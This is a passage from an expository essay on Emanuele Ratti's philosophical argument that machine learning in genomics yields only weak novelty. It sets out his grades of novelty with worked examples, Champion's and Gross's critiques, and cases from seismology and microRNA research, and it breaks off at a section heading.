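# Emanuele Ratti on what kinds of novelty machine learning can generate in genomics

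## Machine learning in molecular biology and Ratti's work before 2020

Emanuele Ratti is a philosopher of biology and data science at the University of Bristol. He took his doctorate in Milan, in a programme that placed philosophers in biomedical laboratories, and much of his work since then has been about how large data sets affect molecular biology. In a 2020 paper in *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*, he asked how new the results of machine learning in genomics can be. He argued that they are new at most in a weak sense, because biologists use what they already know to build, interpret and judge the models. Understanding this argument requires some biology, some machine learning and some familiarity with the earlier work that led him to the question.

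### Genomes and mechanistic models

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T, and the human genome is about three billion units long. Stretches called genes carry the instructions for proteins and other working molecules. Most of the rest does not code for protein, though parts of it control when genes are active. Genomics studies all of this at once instead of one gene at a time. Laboratories read the order of the letters, find positions where people differ from one another or where a tumour differs from healthy tissue, count missing and extra copies of a segment, and measure how much RNA (the working copy of a gene) a cell makes. The field grew quickly after the first releases of the Human Genome Project in 2001. In his doctoral thesis, *The Context of Discovery of Data-Driven Biology*, Ratti (2015) puts the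 cost of that project at 2 billion dollars and the price of sequencing a genome in 2014 at a few thousand.

Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to use their data to build mechanistic models, which explain a phenomenon in terms of parts, their activities and their organisation. In a simple case of gene regulation, a protein called a transcription factor binds a short stretch of DNA near a gene and helps to recruit the enzyme that copies the gene into RNA. The cell then builds a protein from the RNA. The parts here are the transcription factor, the enzyme and the DNA, the activities are binding and copying, and the organisation is the order and position in which these things happen. This model explains why the gene is on, and biologists can test it by deleting the binding site, which should leave the gene silent.

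In *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, Ratti and López-Rubio (2018) describe how the same model can serve as a template, in which "gene" and "transcription factor" stand for any gene and any factor until experiments establish which ones are at work in a particular cell. Ezequiel López-Rubio held posts in both computer science and the philosophy of science.

### How a model comes out of data

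A machine learning model is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a learning algorithm fits to training examples, rather than one that someone writes down in advance. Researchers then check the model on examples they held back.

In supervised learning, each training example has a label giving the correct output, which a person has assigned or an instrument has measured. To find where genes start, researchers collect DNA sequences that they know contain a start site and others that do not, and label them accordingly. The algorithm fits a model to these examples. Researchers then run the model along a whole genome to mark the sequences likely to be start sites.

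Unsupervised learning looks for groups or other structure in unlabelled data. Given the molecular profiles of several hundred tumours (which genes have mutated, which segments have extra copies), a clustering algorithm groups similar profiles together. It does not name the groups or identify their causes. As López-Rubio and Ratti point out in *Data Science and Molecular Biology* (2019), two tumours in one cluster have similar mutations but need not share a mechanism. Researchers can then use the clusters as labels to train a supervised model that assigns new patients' tumours to them.

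Self-supervised learning takes its correct answers from the data. Researchers hide some of the letters in a DNA sequence and train a model to fill them in from the letters on either side. No one has to annotate the sequences, so the training set can include every sequenced genome. To predict hidden letters well, a model must learn regularities in DNA, and researchers can then adapt it to other tasks, such as finding where genes start. Ratti's papers from 2018 and 2019 cover supervised and unsupervised learning but not self-supervised learning, which matters when applying their conclusions to newer models.

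### The claim that data can replace theory

Anderson (2008), then the editor of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* that large data sets were making the old cycle of hypothesis, model and test obsolete. "Correlation is enough," he wrote. His example was Google, which ranked web pages and translated languages without any account of why one page was better than another or what a sentence meant. He argued that science could work in the same way if it had enough data.

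Anderson's best example came from biology. The geneticist Craig Venter had begun sequencing DNA from the ocean in 2003 and from the air in 2005, and had discovered thousands of unknown species without seeing the organisms. According to Anderson, all Venter had for each species was a sequence unlike any other in the database.

The example supports a weaker claim than Anderson wanted, because inferring a new species from an odd sequence requires assuming that DNA tracks descent and that a difference of a certain size separates one species from another. Anderson adds that Venter could guess how an organism lives from its resemblance to better-known ones, but that guess relies on even more biological knowledge. Below, "domain theory" means knowledge of this kind, including a science's models, concepts and working assumptions. The dispute has continued since Anderson's article, and in *The Immortal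 Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) still argues that machine learning cannot draw inferences without conceptual or theoretical resources.

A milder and far more common claim is that machine learning advances science "in unprecedented ways", a view for which Ratti cites several articles from 2013 to 2018 in *Phronesis and Automated Science*. This claim is harder to assess because "unprecedented" can describe the speed and scale of research or the content of its findings. The speed and scale are plainly unprecedented when a consortium profiles thousands of tumours. In 2020, Ratti examined whether the content of the findings is equally new.

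### Mining data for mechanisms

Biologists also argued over data and theory. In 2010 *Nature* printed two short pieces side by side, in which the cancer biologist Robert Weinberg defended "hypotheses first" and Todd Golub defended "data first". Supporters of the data-first approach often called it hypothesis-free. In his thesis, Ratti tests that description by reconstructing, step by step, how such studies reach their results.

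A genome-wide association study, for example, compares people who have a disease with people who do not. The researchers assume that variants common in the population contribute to common diseases, so they look at single-letter variants that occur in at least 1% of people. There are millions of these, and each is in effect a hypothesis about a cause. The researchers then eliminate variants whose frequency does not differ between the two groups by more than a statistical threshold. They repeat the analysis on a second technical platform, then in a fresh sample of people, and some also check whether the variant lies in a stretch of DNA with a relevant biochemical function. The remaining variants go on to further tests of their causal role.

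Ratti finds hypotheses in association studies from the start, but they play a different role than in a classical experiment. He borrows the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters's distinction between theory-driven experiments, which exist to test a theory, and theory-informed experiments, in which theory only indicates where to look. Association studies are theory-informed. In his 2015 article *Big Data Biology*, he argues that some data-driven studies narrow down and develop hypotheses about mechanisms, while others supply generalisations that help with the narrowing. Both fit within the search for mechanisms that molecular biologists were already conducting. In his thesis, he argues that the real disagreement between the two camps is over values, since data-driven biologists prefer generality and traditional biologists prefer depth.

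This is a convincing answer to the "hypothesis-free" claim, but it does not settle how surprising the survivors can be, and one of the thesis's own examples suggests they can be surprising. Mutations in IDH1, a gene involved in cell metabolism, had no known link to cancer. As researchers sequenced more tumours, they found the mutation in 12% of samples of one brain cancer and 8% of samples of one leukaemia. Domain theory was the reason they looked for mutations that recur across tumours, but it had given them no reason to look at metabolism.

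### Prediction against explanation

In 2018 and 2019 Ratti and López-Rubio turned to what happens after the narrowing, and their conclusions were less reassuring. They argued that a mechanistic model explains only if it is "intelligible", meaning that a biologist can use it to reason about how changing one part will alter another, do the experiment, and correct the model. Psychological experiments by Mary Hegarty suggest a limit on how complex such a model can be. People who work out from a diagram how a machine moves do so one component at a time, and they become less able to keep track of the earlier components as they add later ones. No one can therefore turn a model with hundreds of interacting parts into a causal story, even with the help of a computer simulation.

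Ratti and López-Rubio illustrate the problem with PARADIGM, an algorithm that estimates which molecular pathways have gone wrong in a cancer patient. It represents each gene or protein as a node that is active, normal or inactive, and estimates the states of unmeasured nodes from those of their neighbours. The links between nodes come from existing databases and record whether one molecule raises or lowers the activity of another, but not how. Adding nodes can improve the predictions but makes the model harder to follow. PARADIGM does not search for interactions missing from the databases, so it is an example of machine learning that applies recorded biological knowledge to new patients. This limit comes from PARADIGM's design and does not apply to learning algorithms in general.

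The 2019 paper gives the argument a statistical footing. Let *f* be the true relation between inputs and outputs, and *f̂* the model an algorithm fits to a training set. For a new case with input *x* and outcome *Y*, the expected squared error, averaged over possible training sets, is

E[(*Y* − *f̂*(*x*))²] = σ² + (E[*f̂*(*x*)] − *f*(*x*))² + Var(*f̂*(*x*)).

The first term is noise that no model can remove. The second is the square of the bias, the amount by which the model is wrong on average. The third is the variance, which measures how much the model changes when the training data change. López-Rubio and Ratti illustrate the trade-off between bias and variance with a weather forecast. Predicting one average temperature for the whole Earth gives a stable answer that is badly wrong at the poles. Dividing the surface into 510 patches reduces the bias. Using 510,000 patches reduces the bias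 further, but leaves so few weather stations in each patch that one faulty reading can distort the forecast.

Large data sets ease this tension, because more samples reduce the variance of a complicated model. The techniques that handle many samples also handle many input variables, and more variables usually improve prediction. So models grow as they get better at predicting, and larger models are harder to turn into mechanisms. This trade-off is a tendency of research practice rather than a theorem, since nothing in the formula requires a better predictor to have more inputs, and irrelevant inputs can make prediction worse.

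López-Rubio and Ratti checked whether the tendency shows up in real biology by going through the publications of The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American consortium that catalogued the molecular changes in human tumours between 2005 and 2016. For each of 43 papers they recorded the number of samples, the number of mutations or genes associated with the tumour, the algorithms used and the aims. Thirty-one were the consortium's main papers, nearly all about a single type of cancer. Six of these only described the mutations statistically. Ten also placed the mutated genes in known pathways, and 15 went on to sketch mechanisms for a few of them. The other 12 papers compared cancers with one another. Four of them looked for shared mutational signatures, six looked for abstract mechanisms common to several tumour types, and two developed algorithms. None of the 43 gave a full mechanistic explanation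 of a cancer.

The count is consistent with the argument but isn't enough to establish it. López-Rubio and Ratti had no comparison group of cancer papers written without machine learning, and few of those explain a whole cancer either. The consortium also set out to build a catalogue, so its papers might lack mechanisms because nobody was trying to supply them. The finding about aims is firmer, since sorting tumours into subtypes and diagnosing patients are useful even without an explanation. The stricter conclusion, that machine learning models cannot become explanations, depends on a demanding account of explanation, and the philosopher Fridolin Gross later disputed it.

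### Judgement in the analysis

*Phronesis and Automated Science* (2020) argues that machine learning needs biologists even if it mostly makes predictions. The title refers to Aristotle's distinction between *techne*, the rule-based knowledge of how to make something, and *phronesis*, the practical judgement of what a situation calls for. Ratti goes through the decisions in a typical analysis, from choosing the algorithm and input features to evaluating the result, and finds that rules do not settle any of them.

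One of his cases, from a review by Maxwell Libbrecht and William Noble, concerns a researcher who wants to take a model trained to find genes in the human genome and use it on mice. Supervised learning assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, but the distribution for mouse DNA is slightly different. The model will probably do worse on mice, but perhaps well enough for the purpose. Someone has to notice the mismatch, ask whether it has a biological meaning, and decide how much error is acceptable for the project.

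Part of that decision is less mysterious than Ratti suggests, since researchers could measure the error rate directly using a set of known mouse genes. How much error is tolerable does depend on the researcher's goals. Ratti also claims that computers could never take over such decisions, because human intuition is opaque and tied to human biology. This is the weakest part of the chapter, since a machine might choose well in some other way. Ratti also wrote before AI agents could plan and run analyses themselves.

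The narrower point, that knowledge of biology enters at each stage, holds no matter who or what supplies that knowledge. Clustering shows this most clearly. The algorithm returns groups with empty labels, and, as Ratti puts it in a short summary of the chapter, someone has to say which biological objects those labels represent. Whoever does so will use categories that biology already has, which raises the question of how far the result can go beyond them.

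## The 2020 argument: three kinds of novelty and which ones machine learning reaches

Ratti's 2020 paper begins with the point that a result can be new only relative to what a field already knows. Suppose an algorithm finds a correlation between a stretch of DNA and high activity in a nearby gene. How novel this result is depends on whether biologists already knew about the stretch, whether their models can account for its effect, and whether they have a concept for the kind of thing it is. Ratti therefore assesses the novelty of machine learning results field by field rather than in general. The philosopher Heather Champion, who disputes his argument in *Strong Novelty Regained*, explains that he does this because the structure of theory varies from one discipline to another.

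The philosophers Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus give an example in *State of the field* (2013) that helps show why theory matters here. People who grow up in harsh conditions are often small. Some researchers, they write, explain this as an adaptation, since small bodies need less food, while others explain it as harm. The first group could use a measured relation between body mass, food intake and physical performance to test a hypothesis about fitness, and the second could read the same measurements as a record of damage. What the measurements add to knowledge depends on the approach the researchers started with.

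### What Ratti means by theory

Ratti takes his account of theory from Douglas and Magnus, who distinguish four levels. Data are individual observations, including their noise and error. Phenomena are the stable patterns behind the data, which a different procedure would also reveal. Theory consists of the models, laws or postulated causes that explain and predict phenomena. The framework is the partly unstated background to the other three levels, such as assumptions about how the equipment works and when two things count as the same.

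In gene regulation, the data might be RNA counts from one dish of cells, and the phenomenon might be that a gene becomes more active when the cells get hot. The theory would be a model in which heat frees a transcription factor to bind near the gene. The framework would include the categories "gene" and "transcription factor" and the assumption that RNA counts track gene activity.

Douglas and Magnus treat fitting a curve as a step from data to phenomena. In their example, someone measures her desk at 150 centimetres and infers that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She has learned something about the world, but she doesn't have a theory. A machine learning model is also a fitted curve, usually in many dimensions, so by this classification training yields a phenomenon at best. Someone still has to turn the pattern into a biological model. This fits Champion's account of the 2020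 paper, in which a machine learning model only indicates or suggests a change to the models biologists use.

In a mechanistic science, the framework consists largely of what the philosopher of biology Lindley Darden calls the store of the field. The store contains the accepted components from which researchers build mechanistic models, and accepted modules, which are components that already work as a unit. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, by Termine, Ratti and Facchini, gives examples from cell biology. DNA and RNA molecules are components, phosphorylation (the attachment of a phosphate group) is an activity, and the ribosome, which assembles proteins, is a module.

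Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, describes how biologists use such materials. They may fill in a template, which she calls a schema, such as "DNA makes RNA makes protein", or combine known modules into a candidate mechanism. Either way, they describe mechanisms only down to the level of things their field regards as unproblematic. For molecular biologists, these are usually molecules, ions and parts of the cell such as the ribosome.

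Termine and colleagues also describe the framework using the philosopher Helen Longino's notion of an "explanatory model", which specifies what sorts of items can appear in an explanation and how they can relate to one another. For example, biologists can explain why a gene is active by citing a protein that binds DNA, but not by citing the day of the week on which a laboratory processed its samples. If the day correlated with gene activity, they would suspect a fault in the experiment. According to Champion, Ratti thinks that biologists who use machine learning commit themselves to one explanatory model from data collection to the interpretation of the output.

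Ratti's one change to this scheme is to treat theory and framework, which Douglas and Magnus keep separate, as two ways of using the same theory. Biologists use their knowledge of gene regulation as theory when they test whether a transcription factor switches on a gene, and as framework when they label a sequence in a database "transcription factor binding site". This matters for the argument because the knowledge that an algorithm's output might overturn is also the knowledge that biologists use to describe the output.

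### N1, N2 and N3

Ratti grades novelty by how much of a field's theory has to change. The definitions here follow Champion's account, and the examples are hypothetical.

In N1, biologists add a biological model to an existing family of models, which lets them explore their theory in a new direction. Suppose biologists know that factor F switches on several genes by binding next to them. An algorithm groups those genes with gene G, whose regulator nobody knows, and biologists then confirm by experiment that F switches on G as well. They can add the model of F switching on G without changing any of the others, and they already had all its parts.

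N2 is a revision of models that biologists already accept. Suppose that in every accepted model F switches genes on, but an algorithm finds that genes with a binding site for F are switched off whenever a second protein, H, binds beside it. If the finding held up, biologists would have to revise their models so that F's effect depended on H.

N3 is a change in the concepts biologists use to describe phenomena. Suppose gene activity turned out to follow a property of whole chromosome regions that no list of genes, binding sites and proteins could capture. Biologists might have to stop treating the gene as the unit that switches on and off, and they would need a new concept to describe the pattern.

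Some results fall below N1 because they change no model. If biologists have already mapped thousands of binding sites for F in a genome, an algorithm that finds one more has only found another instance of a known kind of site.

### What the algorithms return

In supervised learning, researchers fix the possible answers before training starts. A classifier is a function

*f̂* : *X* → {1, …, *K*},

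where *X* is the set of possible inputs and each of the *K* classes has a definition that comes from biology. Termine and colleagues mention early classifiers in cancer genomics that scored mutations between 0 for neutral and 1 for cancer-causing. Such a classifier might find a thousand harmful mutations that nobody had noticed, but it couldn't report a third kind of mutation. Champion quotes Ratti as calling supervised learning in biology "pervaded by non-novelty", because it automates the identification of entities that biologists have already characterised and formally defined. This is not a judgement about usefulness. A thousand new instances of a harmful mutation could matter more to patients than a new concept.

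Unsupervised learning looks more promising, since nobody tells the algorithm which groups to find. But the groups still need a biological interpretation, as Ratti had noted in his chapter on *phronesis*. A small hypothetical example shows how much that interpretation involves. A laboratory measures how much RNA six yeast genes make at an early and a late stage of cell division, relative to resting cells. The scale is logarithmic, so 1 means a doubling and 2 means a fourfold increase.

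| Gene | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| C | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| X | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| E | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The researchers run a common clustering method, k-means, and ask for two groups. The algorithm starts with two provisional centres, assigns each gene to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its genes, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In doing so it reduces the total squared distance between the genes and their centres,

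*J* = Σₖ Σ_{*i* in group *k*} ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*ₖ‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is the pair of measurements for gene *i* and *μ*ₖ is the centre of group *k*. It ends with A, B, C and X around the point (1.98, 0.05), and D and E around (0.05, 2.0). Gene X is at a squared distance of about 0.03 from the first centre and 6.7 from the second, so its membership is not in doubt. The output is "group 1" and "group 2".

A biologist now looks up the genes. A, B and C all help to copy DNA, and each has a binding site for factor F beside it. Nobody knows what X does. The biologist names group 1 "DNA-copying genes under the control of F", guesses that F also controls X, and finds a binding site for F next to X. Once an experiment confirms the effect, biologists have a new model in which F switches on X, which is an example of N1. The algorithm contributed the grouping, while the ideas of a binding site, a regulating factor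 and a DNA-copying gene came from the store of the field. Champion describes a similar real study, in which the Spellman group measured RNA levels across the cell cycle in 1998 and eventually formed hypotheses about why certain genes behaved alike.

Now suppose that X has no binding site for F. The biologist could decide that the measurement was faulty, or that F switches on some other factor that then switches on X. A bolder biologist could conclude that F sometimes acts on a gene without binding beside it, which would revise the accepted models and so count as N2. According to Champion, Ratti thinks such revisions are possible in principle but not in practice, because researchers rely on existing theory to judge whether an unexpected output is reliable, so an output that conflicts with the theory will tend to look like a mistake.

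Ratti rules out N3. His reason, as Champion reports it, is that biologists must use existing concepts both to label the training examples in supervised learning and to interpret new groups in unsupervised learning. Machine learning in biology therefore either finds instances of what the field has already codified or contributes new models at the level of N1.

### How much depends on the algorithms and how much on biologists

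Some of this argument follows from how the algorithms work and would hold however open-minded biologists were. A classifier can return only the classes in its training labels, and k-means returns groups without names. But labels don't restrict how a model gets from input to answer, and Pizzochero and Ratti later located the novelty of machine learning in that mapping, in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026). The argument from labels also doesn't carry over directly to self-supervised models, because they are trained to predict hidden letters of DNA rather than biological categories.

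A further claim is that whoever interprets an unnamed group can use only concepts the field already has. Biologists do acquire new concepts, often by combining old ones. Darden's example is reverse transcriptase, an enzyme discovered in 1970 that copies RNA back into DNA. Biologists already knew about enzymes, RNA, DNA and copying, but the combination let them propose a new range of mechanisms. They first used it to explain how retroviruses get their genetic material into their hosts' DNA. It then became a module in other proposals, including a 1988 hypothesis, later disproved, that bacteria use reverse transcriptase to produce helpful mutations in response to their environment.

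This history makes it difficult to reject N3 while accepting N2 in principle. If theory and framework are two uses of the same knowledge, a revised model that biologists come to accept can supply new parts for the store, and a series of revisions could lead to a change in concepts. Ratti could reply that biologists would have made the change and the algorithm would only have prompted it. That seems fair, but the same is true of N1, since the algorithm in the yeast example didn't propose that F controls X. If prompting a biologist is enough for N1, it is unclear why it shouldn't be enough for N3.

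The verdict on N2 depends almost entirely on how biologists behave, since nothing prevents an algorithm from finding a pattern that conflicts with accepted models. Checking a result against theory also isn't the same as rejecting it. Suppose a biologist gives a 1% chance to the possibility that the accepted model is wrong about a certain gene. Suppose also that the algorithm reports a conflict 90% of the time when the model is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the model is wrong after one such report is

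(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

The biologist would be right to suspect an error. But if an independent test with the same error rates also finds a conflict, the probability rises to about 0.77. On these numbers, relying on theory delays a revision, and would prevent one only if biologists never ran the second test or were so confident in the accepted model that no realistic number of tests could change their minds.

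Darden describes an episode from the 1950s in which the biochemists Paul Zamecnik and Mahlon Hoagland worked backwards from finished proteins, looking for the high-energy molecule that must come just before amino acids link together. When they isolated it, they were surprised to find it associated with RNA, which had no role in biochemists' reaction schemas. Molecular biologists, reasoning forwards from DNA, had separate reasons to expect RNA to carry the genetic code. The two lines of work met, and biologists revised their account of how cells make proteins. Zamecnik and Hoagland had a molecule they could experiment on, which a cluster or a prediction doesn't provide, so a machine learning result might be less likely to lead to such a revision. Still, the episode suggests that Ratti's "not in practice" is a prediction about biologists and could turn out to be false. Testing it would require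 cases in which machine learning results contradicted an accepted model, and a record of how biologists responded.

### A wider search through existing theory

Ratti does think machine learning makes a notable contribution to discovery in biology. It can help people overcome bias by searching more systematically through the hypotheses a theory implies.

Even a simple schema produces many such hypotheses. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and roughly 1,600 transcription factors, so the schema "factor F regulates gene G" has about 32 million possible instances. If two factors can act together, there are more than 25 billion. No laboratory can test them all, and researchers tend to choose genes they have studied before or that fit their idea of the disease. An algorithm can score every combination by the same rule. Cancer researchers found the IDH1 mutation through a similarly broad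 search that wasn't limited to the genes they suspected.

The checking that Ratti describes limits this benefit. If an algorithm tests 32 million hypotheses and wrongly passes one in a thousand, it produces about 32,000 false leads. Biologists then have to choose which leads to test, and they will probably favour those that make biological sense, which brings back some of the bias that the search removed. The data can be biased too, since a gene that many laboratories have studied will have more and better labels than a neglected one. Machine learning is therefore most likely to offset bias when researchers have measured all the genes in the same way and set aside some of their experiments for leads they would not have chosen themselves.

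### How far the conclusion extends

Ratti's conclusion is about molecular biology and genomics. Champion reports that Ratti expects it to extend to other disciplines with a mechanistic background that researchers interpret qualitatively, and wants studies of novelty in machine learning to start from the theory of the particular field. Termine and colleagues count cell biology, neuroscience, chemistry and parts of physics among the mechanistic sciences, so the conclusion could extend widely.

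Champion sees no clear reason why it should matter that a theory is qualitative. It may matter because conflicts with a quantitative theory are easier to detect. If an equation and a trained model give different positions for a planet, an astronomer can compare both with the observed position. But a biologist can't work out from "F switches on G" how much RNA G should make, so they have to decide whether an unexpected measurement conflicts with that claim at all, and accepted theory has more influence on that decision.

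## Objections and cases from biology, 2022 to 2026

Champion published the most direct reply to Ratti in *Synthese* in 2025. She considers him together with another philosopher of science, Florian Boge, who wrote in 2022 about deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), and she finds the same general argument in both. She calls it the Concept-free Design Argument. It has two premises:

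1. Strong novelty is a change in how scientists conceptualise phenomena.
2. If researchers use existing conceptualisations of a phenomenon to design a model, the model will not lead to significant conceptual change.

It follows that design choices based on existing concepts, such as the choice of training labels, limit how novel the results can be.

The second premise fits only what Ratti says about supervised learning, where biologists fix the labels before training. In unsupervised learning, biologists bring in their concepts after training, when they interpret the groups the model finds, so his argument would apply even to a model designed without any biological concepts. His doubts about N2, the revision of accepted models, also concern a later stage, when biologists decide whether to trust an odd result. Refuting the premise would therefore weaken only his case about labels.

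Boge is more optimistic than Ratti about discovery and worries mainly about understanding. As Champion reports his view, a deep network can predict well even if the numbers inside it don't stand for anything in the world, and it is hard to tell which features of the data it uses. To learn about a mechanism from such a network, scientists need concepts for its inputs and outputs, and enough background knowledge to connect what it has learned to the phenomenon. Boge accepts that deep learning could prompt a radical change of concepts. But where there is little theory to guide interpretation, he expects scientists to make discoveries they cannot understand, unless the "right set of geniuses" is around. In particle physics, for example, researchers can train a network on events labelled only "background" or "anomaly" and then search the anomalies for traces of unknown particles. Boge could call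 an unexplained anomaly a discovery, but it would not yet be N3 on Ratti's scale because no one's concepts have changed.

### Champion's objections

Champion replies that a label identifies a phenomenon without explaining it. A seismologist can record where an aftershock happened without knowing how the main earthquake triggered it, which is the interesting part. Many labels are also recorded outcomes that no one had to classify by hand. This is a good objection to inferring that a result cannot be new just because biologists chose the labels. A classifier that sorts mutations into harmful and neutral might rely on a property of proteins that no one has linked to cancer. But someone would still have to extract that property from the model and describe it, and Ratti's argument about interpretation applies to that step.

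Researchers can also hold their assumptions provisionally. Astronomers sometimes learn what defines a type of event by studying one unusual instance, and exploratory work often alternates between identifying a phenomenon and refining its description. Champion similarly discusses inductive biases, a learning algorithm's built-in preferences for some solutions over others. She thinks it is largely an empirical question whether basing them on existing theory helps or hinders discovery. How far this supports her argument in genomics depends on how easily biologists can revise their labels. She concedes that the amount of work needed to label data by hand suggests the concepts are somewhat stable, and large genomic databases contain a great deal of hand labelling.

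Champion's third objection is to the ranking itself. She argues that N1 is not inherently weaker than N3, because an addition to existing theory can send research in a new direction, while a conceptual change can be minor even though it affects a wide area of knowledge. They disagree partly because Ratti ranks results by how much of a theory has to change, while Champion ranks them by their effect on knowledge and research. The discovery of IDH1 mutations in brain cancer could therefore rank low on his scale and high on hers.

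### Five kinds of strong novelty

Champion proposes five kinds of strong novelty, none of which she considers necessary:

- **Surprise:** a result changes what experts believe about whether an idea is useful.
- **Blindness reduction:** a result makes experts less uncertain about how useful an idea is.
- **Elimination of deep ignorance:** researchers become aware of a true claim they had never considered.
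- **Conceptual change:** researchers acquire new concepts or reorganise old ones.
- **Local theory-independent learning from data:** researchers find patterns without relying heavily on the theory that defines or explains the phenomenon under study.

Her example of surprise comes from quantum optics. Physicists ran a search program over possible arrangements of crystals, prisms and other equipment, and it found a way to produce a ten-dimensional entangled state of light with only two crystals. They had thought that each crystal produced three-dimensional entanglement, which should have allowed at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. When they examined the design, they found an extra event in which the two crystals fire together. The physicists investigated an output that contradicted their expectations, which Ratti thinks biologists are unlikely to do, but they had a quantitative theory they could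 use to trace the extra dimension.

Champion illustrates deep ignorance with a study by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who trained a model to predict which defendants judges would detain before trial. Much of the model's predictive power came from mug shots. The economists generated pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible but had very different predicted chances of detention, and asked people with no special expertise what had changed. They described some faces as more "well-groomed" or "heavy-faced", and the model associated both with release. These are everyday concepts, but earlier research had not considered them as influences on judges. Ratti could classify an equivalent result in biology as N1, because he expects machine learning to supply new hypotheses made from old concepts.

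### The earthquake case

Champion illustrates blindness reduction with a study of aftershocks. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) divided the ground around 118 large earthquakes into cubes five kilometres across. They calculated how the main earthquake had changed the stress in each cube, and labelled the cube 1 if an aftershock occurred there within about a year and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network on about three quarters of the earthquakes and tested it on the rest.

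They measured its performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of aftershock cubes that a model correctly flags against the share of quiet cubes that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area under it has a simple meaning:

AUC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀),

where *s*₁ is the model's score for a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks and *s*₀ its score for a randomly chosen cube without them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.849. A standard physical criterion, the Coulomb failure stress change, reached 0.583. Neither was precise in picking out individual cubes, because most cubes have no aftershocks and false alarms add up. At the thresholds DeVries and colleagues chose, only 6% of the cubes flagged by the network contained aftershocks, compared with 3% for the Coulomb criterion.

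They then compared the network's forecast for idealised faults with 40 candidate quantities. Three of these each explained more than 98% of the variation in the forecast: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises criterion (a measure of distortion), and the sum of the absolute values of the six stress-change components. Seismologists had already used measures of the first two kinds to study aftershocks, but as far as DeVries and colleagues knew, no one had proposed the third. Champion concludes that the network gave researchers reason to think theory could be much improved and helped them see where to look for improvements.

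The case is weaker than she suggests. When DeVries and colleagues used the maximum shear stress or the von Mises criterion alone on the real test data, each scored about 0.847, almost as high as the network. The seismologist Arnaud Mignan and his colleague Marco Broccardo then showed that a network was unnecessary. Mignan (2019) explains in *Forecasting aftershocks* that a single artificial neuron with one measure of stress performs about as well as the original network with its 13,451 adjustable parameters. So does a neuron that uses only the distance from the fault and the average distance the fault slipped. *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (2019) reports that accuracy seems to level off at an AUC of 0.85 to 0.86 however complex the model is.

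Seismologists already knew that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the fault. The network outperformed the Coulomb criterion, but it may have learned this simpler pattern, which DeVries and colleagues hadn't used as their main comparison. How much uncertainty it removed depends on whether one starts from the Coulomb criterion or from the known decline in aftershocks with distance. The network also predicted aftershocks close to the fault, where the Coulomb calculation implied there should be few. If seismologists had revised their theory in response, this would resemble N2. But Mignan suggests that the conflict might disappear if the Coulomb calculation assumed that the main earthquake released all the regional stress. He hadn't fully tested this idea, but it shows how researchers can accommodate an unexpected output by changing an auxiliary assumption rather than the theory.

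Ratti could also reply that his claim is about molecular biology and genomics, while Champion's main machine learning cases come from seismology, economics and astronomy. She acknowledges this limit but objects to treating the theory of one field as a constraint on how philosophers should study novelty. That may be a fair criticism of his method, but her cases from other fields cannot show that he is wrong about genomics.

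### MicroRNAs and the use of predictions in mechanisms

In *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology*, Gross examines a case from Ratti's field involving microRNAs, which are RNA molecules about 22 letters long. They bind to the messenger RNAs from which cells make proteins and cause the cell to break these down faster, which reduces the activity of the corresponding genes. Each microRNA has many targets, and biologists could not predict from the rules of letter pairing alone how tightly it would bind to each one.

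In 2019 David Bartel's group at MIT combined two kinds of experiment with two kinds of model. The first experiment measured in test tubes how tightly six microRNAs bind to 262,144 short RNA sequences. In the second, the researchers made human cells produce large amounts of one microRNA at a time and recorded the effect on the cells' messenger RNAs. They trained a neural network to predict binding strength from the two sequences and passed its predictions to a biochemical model, which calculated how much of the microRNA would sit on each messenger RNA. The chemistry of a single site gives the idea. If *a* is the concentration of free microRNA complexes and *K* is the dissociation constant, which is small when binding is tight, then the microRNA occupies the site for a fraction

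*a* / (*a* + *K*)

of the time. With *a* = 1, a site with *K* = 1 is occupied half the time and one with *K* = 9 a tenth of the time. The biochemical model combines all the sites on a messenger RNA and converts the total into a predicted rate of breakdown. The group fitted both models together, minimising the errors in binding strength and in the measured effects on cells. On microRNAs left out of the training, the result was a 50% improvement over the best existing tools.

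Gross uses the case to argue against the view that biologists must choose between prediction and explanation. Ratti and López-Rubio had argued that as machine learning handles more complex data, biologists become less able to explain phenomena mechanistically. But in this case the network supplied values for a mechanistic model. Gross points out that biologists would accept the same explanation if the binding strengths had come from an instrument, which would not explain those strengths either. Most biologists who study gene regulation stop explaining before they reach the detailed chemistry of binding. He also notes that the number of possible pairings is finite, so a model could in principle cover all of them, whereas temperatures may fall outside a climate model's training data.

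This is a strong answer to the claim about explanation, but it does little to weaken the 2020 claim about novelty. The group found new types of binding site and found that the same type can bind one microRNA much more tightly than another, but both findings came from the test-tube measurements. The network then extended what the group had learned to microRNAs the group had not measured, and its designers built it around known features of RNA pairing. Gross does not grade the result on Ratti's scale, but on that scale the network's own contribution is N1 at most, because it helps biologists add models of particular microRNAs and targets to a family whose general form they already knew.

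### AlphaGenome and measured labels

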